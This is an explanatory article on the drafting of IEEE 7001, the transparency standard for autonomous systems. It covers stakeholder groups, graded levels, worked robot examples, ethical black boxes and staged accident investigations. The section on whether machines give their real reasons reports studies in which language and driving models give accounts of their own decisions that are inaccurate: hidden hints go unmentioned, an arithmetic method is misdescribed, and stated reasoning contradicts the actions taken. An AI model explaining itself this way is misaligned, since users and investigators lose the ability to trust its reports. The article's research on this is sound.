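# Alan Winfield on drafting IEEE 7001, the standard for transparency of autonomous systems

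## What IEEE 7001 is and how it came to be written

IEEE 7001-2021 is a technical standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, meaning systems that can make decisions themselves in response to some input, with varying human involvement. Examples include driverless cars and programs that recommend whether a bank should grant a loan. For each of five groups, from the system's users to accident investigators, the standard sets graded requirements for what that group must be able to learn about the system. Following the standard is voluntary unless a law, licence or contract requires it.

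Alan Winfield, who chaired the group that wrote IEEE 7001, is an engineer by training. According to his evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2017), he worked in industry on safety-critical systems, a category that includes aircraft autopilots and train brakes, returned to academia around 1992, co-founded what is now the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and became professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England. He also helped to draft BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots published in 2016.

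A technical standard is a published document that records an agreed way of making, testing or describing something. Most people never notice them, but Winfield notes in his 2019 article *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI* that separate international standards cover manual toothbrushes, electric toothbrushes and toothpaste. Some standards offer guidance, while others, including IEEE 7001, set requirements. Its publisher, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), is a professional body that had over 400,000 members in more than 160 countries in 2016. Its standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association, also produced the Wi-Fi standard.

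### From an ethics initiative to a standard

The IEEE Standards Association began a worldwide initiative on the ethics of AI and autonomous systems in April 2016, and Winfield became co-chair of its General Principles committee. The committees worked mostly by telephone, met in The Hague at the end of August, and on 13 December released the first version of a long document, *Ethically Aligned Design*, for public comment. In a blog post of the same name, Winfield (2016) likened the document to the open requests for comments that defined the internet. He was pleased that philosophers, lawyers, social scientists and diplomats had worked on it alongside engineers.

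Transparency was the third of four general principles in IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016). The committee called a system transparent if someone can discover how and why it made a decision or, for a robot, acted as it did. The committee worried that people who do not understand a system are more likely to be harmed by it, and that a lack of transparency makes it harder to work out afterwards who was responsible. It therefore recommended new standards with "measurable, testable levels of transparency". It also outlined mechanisms such as a button that makes a domestic robot explain what it has just done.

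That recommendation and the standards project must have developed together, because *Ethically Aligned Design* already listed P7001, as the project was known while in draft, among the standards projects that IEEE had approved. In the published standard, IEEE gives a simpler account, describing the working group as a "direct response" to the recommendation. Winfield co-chaired the committee that asked for the standard and then chaired the group that wrote it. This overlap is not improper, since expert volunteers draft most standards, and it helps explain why the finished text stays so close to the original principle.

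The drafting took about five years. By early 2019 P7001 was one of fourteen projects in the same series, with others on data privacy, algorithmic bias and children's data. The group's members later published a description of the June 2020 draft. IEEE approved the standard on 8 December 2021, which is why its name includes that year, and published it on 4 March 2022. The university's record for *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022) lists twenty contributors besides Winfield.

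### The January 2017 posts

Winfield set out the thinking behind the project in two blog posts at the start of 2017. The first, on 1 January, was about safety. Algorithms now decide loan applications, rank search results that may sway how people vote, and brake driverless cars. Winfield considered all of these safety-critical, but argued that engineers were not applying to them the techniques they use to prove an autopilot safe. He attributed this mainly to machine learning. Certifiers assume that a system will never change, but a learning system changes its behaviour by definition, so its certificate becomes invalid once it has learned something. Artificial neural networks added to the problem, in his view, because nobody could inspect a trained network and see why it made a given decision. He thought engineers could eventually solve the safety problem for learning systems, but that the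 opacity of neural networks might be insoluble. He thought designers could avoid that opacity by using other methods, and accepted that this would slow AI development.

Five days later, in *The infrastructure of life 2*, Winfield (2017) turned to transparency as a foundation for public trust. His principle was that people should always be able to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision. He had called this principle "simple" on 1 January, and on 6 January he called it "radical". It is simple to state but radical in effect, because taken literally it rules out a good deal of machine learning. Winfield drew that conclusion himself in October 2017, when he told the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that people should not be using systems that are not transparent, "such as deep learning systems". He expected many in the AI community to be cross with him for it, and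 he conceded that the principle is much easier to state than to satisfy.

The post of 6 January also named five groups to whom a system must be transparent: users, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, lawyers or expert witnesses, and wider society. Winfield presented the list as his own belief and a work in progress. The same five groups had appeared three weeks earlier in *Ethically Aligned Design*, with nearly identical reasons, though the committee's legal group also included judges and juries. The committee therefore deserves at least as much credit for the list. Winfield's more distinctive remark was that it should be illegal to operate an autonomous system without something like a flight data recorder.

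### What survived the drafting

Winfield's reflections on the work are scattered over his blog, his evidence to Parliament, the 2019 article and talks such as *Ethical Standards in robotics and AI* (Winfield, 2019), where P7001 was the case study. The fullest account of the drafting is *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper he wrote with twelve others. However, it describes the draft of June 2020 and appeared in July 2021, some months before IEEE approved the final text. Winfield and his co-authors also state in a footnote that they speak only for themselves, not for the working group or IEEE.

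The published standard kept the five groups. Winfield had left room in 2017 for further categories, but the working group added none. The aim of measurable, testable levels also stayed, almost word for word. The principle expanded slightly, as IEEE now asks that people should always be able to "understand why and how the system behaved". This covers behaviour as well as decisions, and "understand" is arguably a stricter requirement than "find out".

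In 2017 Winfield wrote that transparency matters to users because it builds trust. By 2021 the wording had become "both builds and calibrates confidence", which is an improvement because a user who learns that a robot is unreliable ought to trust it less. The group for wider society now included bystanders. Winfield had at first asked for documentary-style science communication for this group, which is hard to build into a product. The draft instead sets requirements a manufacturer can meet, beginning with a rule, taken from a 2016 proposal by Toby Walsh, that people should be unlikely to mistake an autonomous system for anything else and that it should identify itself at the start of any interaction. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data the system records. The legal group was renamed at the end of the process, and the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous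 Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* lists it as "expert advisors in administrative actions or litigation".

Winfield had expected the standard to recommend ways to fix any shortcomings a designer found. However, IEEE states in the published text that the standard specifies what transparency must be present but gives designers no advice on how to provide it. Because the standard is voluntary, it also could not include the call to outlaw robots without recorders, though it still requires a recorder of some kind to help accident investigators.

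### The definitions

Winfield and colleagues cite a survey that found transparency in 73 of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, and they complain that each set has its own vague definition. In the British principles of robotics of 2011, which Winfield helped bring about, a transparent robot is chiefly one whose users can tell that it is a machine. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, treats transparency as a means of understanding and challenging the outcomes of a system's decisions. The working group wanted only a definition that would work inside one standard.

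The draft defines transparency as "the transfer of information from an autonomous system or its designers ...". The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented at a level of abstraction and in a form meaningful to the stakeholder.

The word "honest" excludes anything false or deceptive, so a robot that gives a fluent but invented reason for what it did is not transparent, even if its user is satisfied. This condition is hard to meet when the listener is a layperson. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) claims that any human-friendly explanation of a sufficiently complex system must be a "partially inaccurate simplification or a complete lie". If that is right, honesty and meaningfulness conflict whenever a complicated system has to explain itself to an ordinary person. The draft leaves some room for simplification, because it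 allows for levels of abstraction, and leaving out detail is not in itself deceptive. But the definition does not specify where simplification becomes deception.

Naming the designers matters because much of what explains a robot's behaviour lies in choices people made while building it. Winfield and colleagues treat designers as responsible agents who also owe information, which can range from records of development decisions to interactive manuals. A simple machine that cannot generate explanations may therefore still be transparent through its documentation. Companies also find it harder to use the excuse that their system is a black box, because they can still disclose how they trained and tested it.

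Explainability is one part of transparency. The draft defines it as the extent to which non-experts have access to a system's internal state and decision-making processes. A data log that only an engineer can read therefore provides transparency without explainability. The paper also notes that an explanation does not necessarily make a system's actions completely transparent.

These definitions come from the draft, and the published standard may word them differently. IEEE offers the published standard free through its GET programme (IEEE, 2022).

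### Five groups and one care robot

Suppose a care robot works in the home of an elderly woman, and one evening she trips over it.

Long before the accident, she needed to be able to predict what the robot would do. A manual might help, but it would be better if she could ask the robot why it had just done something, or what it would do if she fell, and get a plain answer. A visiting neighbour needs less, but still needs to know that the robot is a machine and whether it is recording. The public needs a basic understanding of how such robots work to argue sensibly about whether to allow them.

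Safety certifiers assess a robot before it goes on sale. They need a technical specification and evidence that the maker has verified the robot (checked that it was built correctly) and validated it (checked that it is the right thing for the job). For the higher grades they may also need the source code and, if the robot learns, details of where its training data came from.

After the fall, an accident investigator wants a record of what happened around the robot in the preceding minutes and, ideally, of the robot's internal decisions. The spoken answer that suited the owner is little use to the investigator because it is a summary that itself needs checking. A lawyer or expert witness then has to interpret the investigator's findings, and will also want to know about the company, such as whether it had proper quality management and had assessed the ethical risks of its product.

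Giving everyone all the information would not meet these needs. The owner would learn nothing from the source code, so it would be odd to call the robot transparent to her just because she had a copy.

### What the standard covers, and who uses it

The standard applies to both robots and software. Winfield and colleagues list vehicles, drones and robot toys as well as chatbots, medical diagnosis programs and facial recognition. IEEE's published scope is equally broad but singles out systems that could cause physical, psychological, societal, economic, environmental or reputational harm. It includes systems that use machine learning and the data sets used to train them, but excludes the transparency of one autonomous system to another. IEEE intends the standard as an "umbrella" under which other groups might later write more specific standards for areas such as vehicles or healthcare.

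Specifiers, designers, manufacturers, operators and maintainers use the standard, but most of them are not in the five stakeholder groups it is meant to benefit. In the 2019 edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, IEEE widened the certifiers' group to "creators", which would have made designers beneficiaries as well, but the working group kept them only as users. To show that transparency differs from person to person, Winfield liked to contrast an elderly relative with the engineer who repairs her care robot. The relative belongs to one of the five groups, but the engineer, oddly, appears only among the standard's users, as a maintainer.

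## Can transparency be measured? The group's method and the difficulties it reported

Transparency has no unit, and no instrument can measure it the way a meter measures a robot's energy consumption. Winfield and colleagues admit that measuring it might at first seem impossible, but they start from what people can do with a system. How well a user understands a robot depends a great deal on how its maker presents the documentation, and what an accident investigator can discover ranges from nothing to a detailed timeline of events. An outsider can check for differences like these, so the working group decided early in the drafting to describe transparency as a series of thresholds.

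For each of the five stakeholder groups, the scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most anyone could achieve). Each threshold is a requirement, which a system meets if it can be shown to have the specified property. The group chose five steps as a compromise, since more would have given finer grades but made neighbouring grades hard to tell apart.

The resulting numbers are ranks. Level 4 is more demanding than level 2 on the same scale, but a system at level 4 is not twice as transparent as one at level 2. Level 3 for users cannot be compared with level 3 for investigators, so an average across the groups would be meaningless.

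### The levels for users and investigators

These are the levels for two of the groups in the June 2020 draft, shortened and worded for robots only:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the scene around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
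| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function, with a displayed or spoken answer | A log that follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools from the designers that help investigators to visualise the log |

Each level of the investigators' scale includes the ones below it, because a record of a robot's reasons is of little use without a record of the decisions they led to. The user levels are not cumulative. Someone with a good simulation of the robot may have no use for a printed manual, so a designer can provide level 2 instead of level 1, or provide both. A proper assessment therefore lists every user level the robot meets, because a buyer could not tell from the highest number alone whether there is a manual.

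Winfield had ranked the two question-answering functions in this order by November 2019, when he called "what would you do if...?" the higher level in a talk. The ranking makes sense because a "why" question concerns one past event, whereas a "what if" question requires the robot to predict its own behaviour in a situation it has not met.

The difficult step for investigators is from level 3 to level 4, because the reasons for a decision lie inside the robot's control system, which outside equipment cannot normally reach. According to the IEEE Standards Association, investigators of driverless car accidents could tell from the cars' recorder data what went wrong but not why.

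The wording changed before publication. Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024), in *Mind The Gap*, used the draft of August 2021 and found no significant differences from the published standard in the parts they studied. In that draft, the working group defined level 5 for users as a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context. Level 1 had become "accessible information", including scenarios and general principles of operation. The group had also changed "honest" information to "truthful" information in its definition of transparency.

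### Whether designers can apply the test

Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who design or build algorithmic systems and interviewed 22 of them in late 2021. Each interviewee considered one of the first three user levels in one of two scenarios from the standard's appendices, a video site's content moderation or a lender's credit scoring. Four found the level appropriate, eleven found it appropriate under certain conditions, and seven did not find it appropriate.

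One software engineer with 30 years' experience tried to decide whether he had met level 1 and concluded, "Nope, can't answer that question." He did not know who the users were, what they needed to know or whether any of them had a disability. His objection is fundamental because the method depends on a yes-or-no answer. It is less of a problem for levels that can be checked as a matter of fact, such as whether a robot keeps a time-stamped log, than for those that require a judgement about people, such as whether information is "accessible".

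The survey also casts some doubt on the order of the levels. Half the respondents thought interactive training material (level 2) would be difficult to provide, while a little over a third thought the same of each of the two question-answering functions above it. The samples were small and drawn mostly from Europe, and most of the interviewees did not use standards for this kind of work. Their answers are better evidence of how newcomers see the levels than of how a trained assessor would apply them.

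### Where the group set the bar

The working group wrote the levels to challenge designers, as other standards in the IEEE series do, rather than basing them on existing products, which would have let most well-designed robots score highly. Level 1 covers what a well-designed system already has or could easily add. The higher levels are steadily more demanding, and some depended on research still under way in 2021. The group allowed for advances in the near and medium term, such as better explanations of machine learning, but ignored artificial general intelligence and machine consciousness. Winfield had planned such a range from the start. In Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), a reprint of his January post, he described levels running from a minimum up to the highest achievable.

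The draft's rule for compliance is much less ambitious, requiring only that a system reach level 1 for at least one stakeholder group. A robot with a user manual would comply even if it had no recorder, it did not identify itself to bystanders as a machine, and its maker had given safety certifiers no evidence of testing. Winfield and colleagues expect practically every present-day robot to have a manual, so practically all of them would comply.

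For this reason they call it "misleading" to say only that a system is compliant. The correct description gives the level the system reached for each group, which is what a System Transparency Assessment produces. How high those levels should be depends on the harm the system could do, and they leave that decision to an ethical risk assessment. Level 1 for a single group might be enough for a harmless product with a narrow use.

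The warning is right, but it does little to protect buyers. Someone who sees "compliant" on a box is unlikely to know to ask for the five scores, and the seller's claim would be true. A simple remedy would be to let makers claim compliance only if they also state the levels for all five groups.

### The six difficulties

Winfield and colleagues list six difficulties that the group met in drafting. The field was young, so it was hard to judge what a standard could reasonably require at the time, let alone later in the standard's life. Deep neural networks made this problem acute, because many people want to use them and they are hard to explain. The group also struggled to foresee what people would want transparency for, which made it hard to decide what to require or how to test it. Choosing a medium was difficult too. A diagram may be clearer than the written or spoken explanation that people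 tend to assume is needed, and an alarm is better if everyone nearby has to be told at once. Transparency can also conflict with security, which often relies on secrecy, and with privacy, since a toy that explains its behaviour may reveal something about the child who owns it.

The other two difficulties are more serious, because more information could leave people no wiser or even mislead them. One is whether raw information such as a log is enough or needs interpretation. The other is that explanations can make people overconfident. Winfield and colleagues cite a study in which this happened, and *Walk the Talk?* (2025) gives the same warning about language models, whose explanations can be plausible but inaccurate.

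A robot that runs on a neural network could log everything, including every internal value, in a form that nobody can understand. This robot would not be transparent under the draft's definition, which requires information to be in a form that is meaningful to the stakeholder. But it could still pass the test for a data log, which checks only whether the robot has one. Visualisation tools (level 5) would help investigators navigate the log, but even a clear picture of millions of numbers may not contain anything a person would recognise as a reason for what the robot did.

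Konstantinos Karachalios, then managing director of the IEEE Standards Association, made a similar point when he gave evidence with Winfield to the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in October 2017. He said that access to a system's source code is full transparency, but "it does not explain anything". He used "transparency" to mean openness, which is less than the draft definition requires.

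Members of the working group discussed whether interpretation was even desirable, because a system that interprets its own behaviour may introduce errors or bias. The draft partly avoids this problem by treating stakeholder groups separately, with explanations for users and logs for investigators. An investigator can in principle check a robot's answer to its owner against the log. But if the logged "reasons" are themselves explanations generated by a neural network, the investigator has nothing independent to check them against.

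Winfield and colleagues accept that several of the higher levels need techniques that were not ready in 2021, including the "why" and "what if" functions for users and the stronger forms of verification for systems that learn. They argue that assessing learning systems is still valuable, "even–and especially" if it exposes gaps in them. This is a good argument, because an assessment can record a zero that a sales brochure would leave out, but it depends on the maker publishing that zero.

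### Winfield's stricter view

In his evidence to the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, Winfield took what he called "a very hard line" on being able to find out why a system made a decision. He said it was "absolutely unacceptable" to accept the decision of a medical diagnosis system or a mortgage recommender without understanding it. Viscount Ridley asked whether AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, already failed that requirement, since nobody knew why it had made one of its best-known moves. Winfield agreed that it did. He challenged AI researchers to invent explainable systems, which he did not think was technically impossible. The committee's chairman suggested that it was already too late. Winfield conceded that it might be, but said that regulation could still rule out a diagnosis system that nobody can explain.

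Ridley then asked whether how much transparency is needed might depend on the situation, so that an opaque game-playing program would be acceptable but an opaque diagnosis would not. Winfield agreed and said he was mainly concerned with safety-critical systems. He used that term broadly, for any system whose failure could cause physical, financial or psychological harm, so it still covers systems that make mortgage decisions.

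Winfield made a larger concession when he said he absolutely agreed with Lord Giddens that medicine could never make every human decision transparent and relies instead on professional ethics and people's ability to question decisions. But if those safeguards are enough for a doctor, it is not obvious why a diagnostic program should meet a stricter requirement. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers some reasons. Investigators can check a professional's account against documents and other evidence, but users of AI often fail to check its account in this way. The law and ordinary morality also forbid arbitrarily inspecting a person's thoughts, while engineers are free to examine the inside of a model.

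The strict view and the graded standard differ on how to treat a system that nobody can explain. In 2017 Winfield held that a hospital should not use such a system for diagnosis. Under the draft standard, its maker could supply a manual, record the other scores as zero and call the system compliant. Winfield and colleagues still give the strict principle as the general principle behind the standard in the published text, but the draft's compliance rule does not enforce it. The two positions are compatible only if a customer, regulator or risk assessor sets a minimum level on the standard's scale for each use.

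### Whether machines give their real reasons

In 2021 it was hard to get a robot to answer "why" and "what if" questions. Language models have largely solved this problem, because a robot equipped with one can reply fluently to almost any question. The remaining problem is whether the reply describes the real causes of the robot's behaviour, a property researchers call faithfulness.

Barez and colleagues review the evidence on chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. In one kind of experiment, researchers add a suggested answer to a question and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions that the suggestion influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Both models date from early 2025 and are well behind current ones. Another experiment examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and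 59. Part of the calculation was a rough match to a remembered pattern, a number near 36 plus a number near 60. When researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its explanation described the school method of adding the digits and carrying.

Written reasoning still has some value despite these findings. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that tests with planted hints can overstate the problem, and that on hard tasks a model may need the written steps to reach its answer. But engineers often trust the reasoning without checking it. Among 37 papers on autonomous robots that used chain-of-thought, Barez and colleagues found 14 whose methods or safety arguments relied on it as a true account of how the model worked.

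Researchers can also compare a robot's explanation with what the robot does. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, studied driving models that describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre, name it and then plan a path. They checked five links in this chain, such as whether the path carries out the stated manoeuvre, and counted an explanation as consistent only if all five held. On about 20,000 driving scenarios from Germany, explanations from a model trained to drive accurately were consistent 43% of the time. Adding a reward for consistency raised this to 61% but slightly reduced accuracy.

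The same models did far worse when Foutter and colleagues edited hazards into 66 scenes. The reasoning and the planned path both responded properly to the hazard, and agreed with each other, in only 4.5% to 7.6% of cases. A driving model can produce sensible reasoning that its plan doesn't follow. For example, when there was a cyclist in the road, one model's reasoning was to slow down, but its planned path sped up. Because the images were artificial and another AI model judged the results, the percentages are weak evidence of how often such failures happen on real roads.

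Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, found a similar mismatch in robot arms. A robot could correctly plan to pick up a can of soup, then pick up the cream cheese instead. Their remedy corrects the action rather than the explanation. The robot generates several possible movements, simulates the results and carries out the one that best fits its written plan.

For the "what if" function, the most relevant evidence is more encouraging. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do in a similar case. They asked other AI models to make such predictions about 18 language models, with and without the explanations, and calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

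gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if observers were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain would be 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from the model itself helped more than explanations from other models, including stronger ones, so a model's explanations seem to contain some information specific to how it decides.

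But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the vehicle continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it steered into the men, so an owner relying on the stated principle would have predicted the wrong action.

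An assessor should read "honest" in the draft as a requirement on the information itself, which the later word "truthful" makes plainer. A car that announces it is slowing down while it accelerates therefore breaks the requirement, whether or not anything in it intends to deceive. This differs from honesty in people, which is partly a matter of intention, so someone who sincerely gives a mistaken reason is not lying. Omissions are harder to judge. A model that leaves out the hint it relied on may not have written anything false, but it has still given its user the wrong idea of why it answered as it did.

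The test for level 3 therefore needs a second part that tests the robot's answers. Almost any robot with a language model can now pass a check for a "why did you just do that?" function, so the check alone reveals little. Testing the answers is difficult because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers have to use indirect measures, which can lead to different conclusions, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests are unsuitable for models' explanations of themselves. The tests are also better at exposing false explanations than at confirming true ones. Foutter and colleagues point out that a model can give a perfectly consistent explanation even though it chose its action in some other way. An assessor could at least report the results of faithfulness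 tests next to any claim that a system explains itself, as Barez and colleagues recommend.

Designers can avoid much of this trouble by building explanations from the mechanism that controls the robot. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) does this for robots that run on a behaviour tree, an explicit branching structure of conditions and actions. The answer to a "why" question comes from the tree, so it is faithful to the robot's reasoning. It may also be easier to follow, since an earlier user study found explanations built from templates more understandable and trustworthy than ones from a language model. The method only works for robots that a behaviour tree can control, a kind of restriction Winfield was willing to accept in 2017.

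## What happens when the standard is applied to robots

The 2021 paper on the draft contains two worked examples, one for each way of using the standard. A System Transparency Assessment (STA) grades an existing system, while a System Transparency Specification (STS) sets the levels required of a new one. Winfield and colleagues made up the robots in both examples. They use the British guide BS 8611 to decide how much transparency a robot needs.

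### RoboTED, a teddy bear

BS 8611 sets out ethical risk assessment, which follows the usual steps of a safety assessment. A team lists the hazards, judges how likely and how serious the harm would be, and decides how to reduce it. But the guide defines harm more broadly, to include damage to people's psychological well-being, to society and to the environment as well as physical injury. It lists 20 hazards, including deception, addiction and loss of privacy, with advice on reducing each one.

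Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, tried the method on an imaginary robot teddy bear. RoboTED recognises its owner's face, tells stories, crawls, and talks using a chatbot on a remote server. It also has a child-minder mode that lets parents watch, listen and speak through the bear. Winfield and Winkle rated each risk high, medium or low. Tripping over the bear was a medium risk, which a crawling noise would reduce. Parents' reliance on the child-minder mode was a high risk, and Winfield and Winkle recommended removing the mode. Another high risk was that the bear kept no record of its actions, so nobody could properly investigate if it harmed a child. They proposed a secure recorder that would store data inside the bear and keep only the last few hours.

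When Winfield and colleagues later graded RoboTED, they assumed that its maker had added this recorder. Without it, the bear would have scored 0 for transparency to investigators.

| Group | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents, covering the risks of addiction, deception and over-trust as well as security and privacy; an interactive online guide for parents and children |
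| Public and bystanders | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it starts up or wakes |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | A certificate under the European standard for electric toys, with descriptions of the system and how the maker validated it |
| Accident investigators | 2 | The added recorder |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | The ethical risk assessment, which the maker can supply |

The certificate covers the safety of electric toys, but none of the four risks that Winfield and Winkle rated high was electrical. Because the chatbot runs on a remote server, a recorder inside the bear could log what the child and the bear said, but not how the chatbot arrived at its replies. If the bear said something that distressed a child, investigators could not tell from the log why it said it.

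### nextVac, a hospital cleaner

nextVac is a fictional company that makes robot vacuum cleaners for homes and wants to sell a new model to hospitals, clinics and care homes. Its staff visit these places to find out what cleaners and managers need, and then write the STS.

| Group | Level | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A full manual on use and maintenance; an interactive guide for operators and facilities managers |
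| Public and bystanders | 2 | An obviously mechanical appearance, lights and sounds that indicate what the robot is doing, visible cues to its sensors, and public information about the data it stores |
| Safety certifiers | 3 | Safety certification, descriptions of the system and its validation, and a simulation of the robot |
| Accident investigators | 3 | A log that includes high-level decisions but no personal data |
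| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | Certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance, and audit trails for all three |

The company leaves out the two question-answering functions for users because the robot has only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds can indicate. It leaves out the higher levels for investigators for a similar reason, and because the robot does not learn. This is sensible, since an investigator can usually work out from the sensor readings why a machine with a dozen fixed behaviours chose one of them. Winfield and colleagues recommend writing down the reasons for such omissions, but they give none for the levels they chose for the other three groups.

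In 2021, nextVac could not yet meet the Level 3 it had specified for investigators. That level requires a log that follows an open or industry standard, and Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that no such standard existed for robots in general.

### How much transparency is enough

BS 8611 is older than the levels, so it has no rule for converting a risk into a level. The team has to work out what information would prevent a harm or explain it afterwards, and who would need it. For RoboTED, the risk of an unexplained injury led to the recorder. nextVac writes its STS first, then a product specification, then an ethical risk assessment, and repeats the cycle until the design is feasible and addresses the risks. The risk assessment can therefore lead nextVac to raise a level that was too low in the first STS.

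The results depend a great deal on the team doing the assessment. Winfield and Winkle call the process subjective and point out that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as over-trust. *ff4ERA* (2025), which proposes a more quantitative method based on fuzzy logic, lists uncertainty, vagueness and incomplete information as the main obstacles. BS 8611's list of hazards is also incomplete. Winfield and Winkle had to add lack of transparency, so a team that used only the original list could have missed the risk that led to RoboTED's recorder.

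The standard produces five separate grades because a high grade for one group does not help another. RoboTED's highest grades are 2, 1, 2, 2 and 2, an average of 1.8. If the maker removed the recorder but earned level 4 for lawyers by adding governance processes and audit trails, the grades would be 2, 1, 2, 0 and 4, and the average would still be 1.8. A single score would let the better paperwork offset the loss of the recorder, even though nobody could then investigate the toy's accidents.

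The two examples show that people can follow the method from start to finish and get usable design requirements from it. They cannot show that different assessors would agree, because members of the group that wrote the levels also invented the evidence. Even with this evidence, a second assessor might have asked for a quality management certificate before giving RoboTED level 2 for lawyers. Most of the scales are cumulative, and level 1 for lawyers in the nextVac example is certified quality management, but RoboTED gets level 2 with no mention of it.

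Invented products also cannot show whether grading improves real products or helps users understand them. Researchers could study the second question by comparing robots' STA grades with people's answers to a questionnaire developed in *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024). The questionnaire measures only how transparent people find a robot, including how explainable and predictable it seems, so a robot that gives fluent but false explanations might score well.

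### The ethical black box

Researchers have done the most practical work on the needs of accident investigators, partly because Winfield was developing recorders at the same time. In 2017 he and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed that all robots should carry an "ethical black box". *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) explains that the name reflects their view that it would be unethical for a robot not to have one.

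The box stores what the robot's sensors detected, what its control system decided (ideally with the reasons), what commands went to the motors and how the motors moved. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the box cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Once the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. An aircraft's recorder works the same way and typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data.

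Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, published a draft open standard for these devices. It covers social robots, meaning robots that interact with people. Each record consists of labelled fields in plain text, with the date, the time and a checksum for detecting corrupted data. There are three types:

- One "meta data" record identifies the robot, its maker and a responsible person.
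- One "data data" record gives the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest.
- The remaining "robot data" records can hold battery level, motor positions, sensor readings, camera stills, sound clips, users' commands, the robot's replies, and its decisions with reasons.

The suggested schedule is to log movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, camera images every ten seconds, and commands as they occur. In one sample record, a small wheeled robot turns left and logs decision 0020 with the reason "obstacle detected". Two seconds is a long gap when a collision can be over in a fraction of that time.

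Every field in the robot data records is optional except times, record sizes and checksums, so a box could follow the draft without storing anything about what the robot sensed, decided or did.

*A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) specified only the data and its format. Winfield therefore called the draft incomplete and asked for comments. His model, as with *Ethically Aligned Design*, was the internet's requests for comments. He also hoped that manufacturers would be more likely to build the recorders if the standard was open, since anyone could read and use it for free.

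Version 0.1 specifies a 64-bit checksum but leaves room for only eight hexadecimal characters, which hold 32 bits. The checksum can catch accidental errors but not tampering, because anyone who altered a record could recalculate it. Winfield and colleagues themselves note that the log could help a robot answer "why did you just do that?", but that the robot would have to read its own recorder, which breaks the rule that data flows only one way.

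### RoboTIPS and its staged accidents

RoboTIPS was a five-year project, begun in March 2019, to develop both the black box and a process for investigating robot accidents. Winfield and colleagues first worked through a fictional case in which Rose, an elderly woman, falls in her kitchen and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. The investigators use why-because analysis, linking events to their causes and testing each link by asking whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one.

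The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall. It failed to call for help chiefly because it had lost its connection to the home's central hub, and disinfectant had almost certainly damaged its sensors. The log shows that the robot had repeatedly asked aloud for help with the connection, a problem Rose probably did not understand. The investigators recommend that it alert a maintenance engineer instead.

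The pandemic then closed the laboratory, so the team moved the scenario online, using illustrations and a narrator. In November 2020, they asked 22 people to play a neighbour who finds Rose on the floor (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021, *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*). Straight afterwards, a fictional manager questioned the participants about what they had seen. Several did not recall the robot speaking or moving closer, even when prompted. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that some may have been distracted at home. However, real witnesses have distractions too, and they usually give evidence much later.

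Winfield reports that the first staged accident was a pilot in April 2022 with a humanoid robot called Pepper. Five colleagues played the victim (now Ross) and the witnesses. Two investigators, who had not been told the story, examined the scene, interviewed the witnesses and read the robot's log. They correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident. According to RoboTIPS, new investigators also worked it out at the full event in July. In June 2023 the project investigated a fictional girl's distress after a software virus changed the behaviour of her robot dog. The team staged only the investigation, for ethical and practical reasons. The investigators found the cause.

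The project had planned to use an autonomous vehicle for its third accident, but in February 2024 it used a powered exoskeleton, a wearable frame that helps with lifting. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which Paul, a warehouse worker wearing the device, gets into a scuffle with a colleague, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then carries on alone against his manager's advice. The exoskeleton loses power while he is lifting a box, and the box hits him in the face. The recorder was meant to store 12 values every second, covering muscle signals, the device's decisions to move, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. A fault that day stopped it from capturing the muscle signals.

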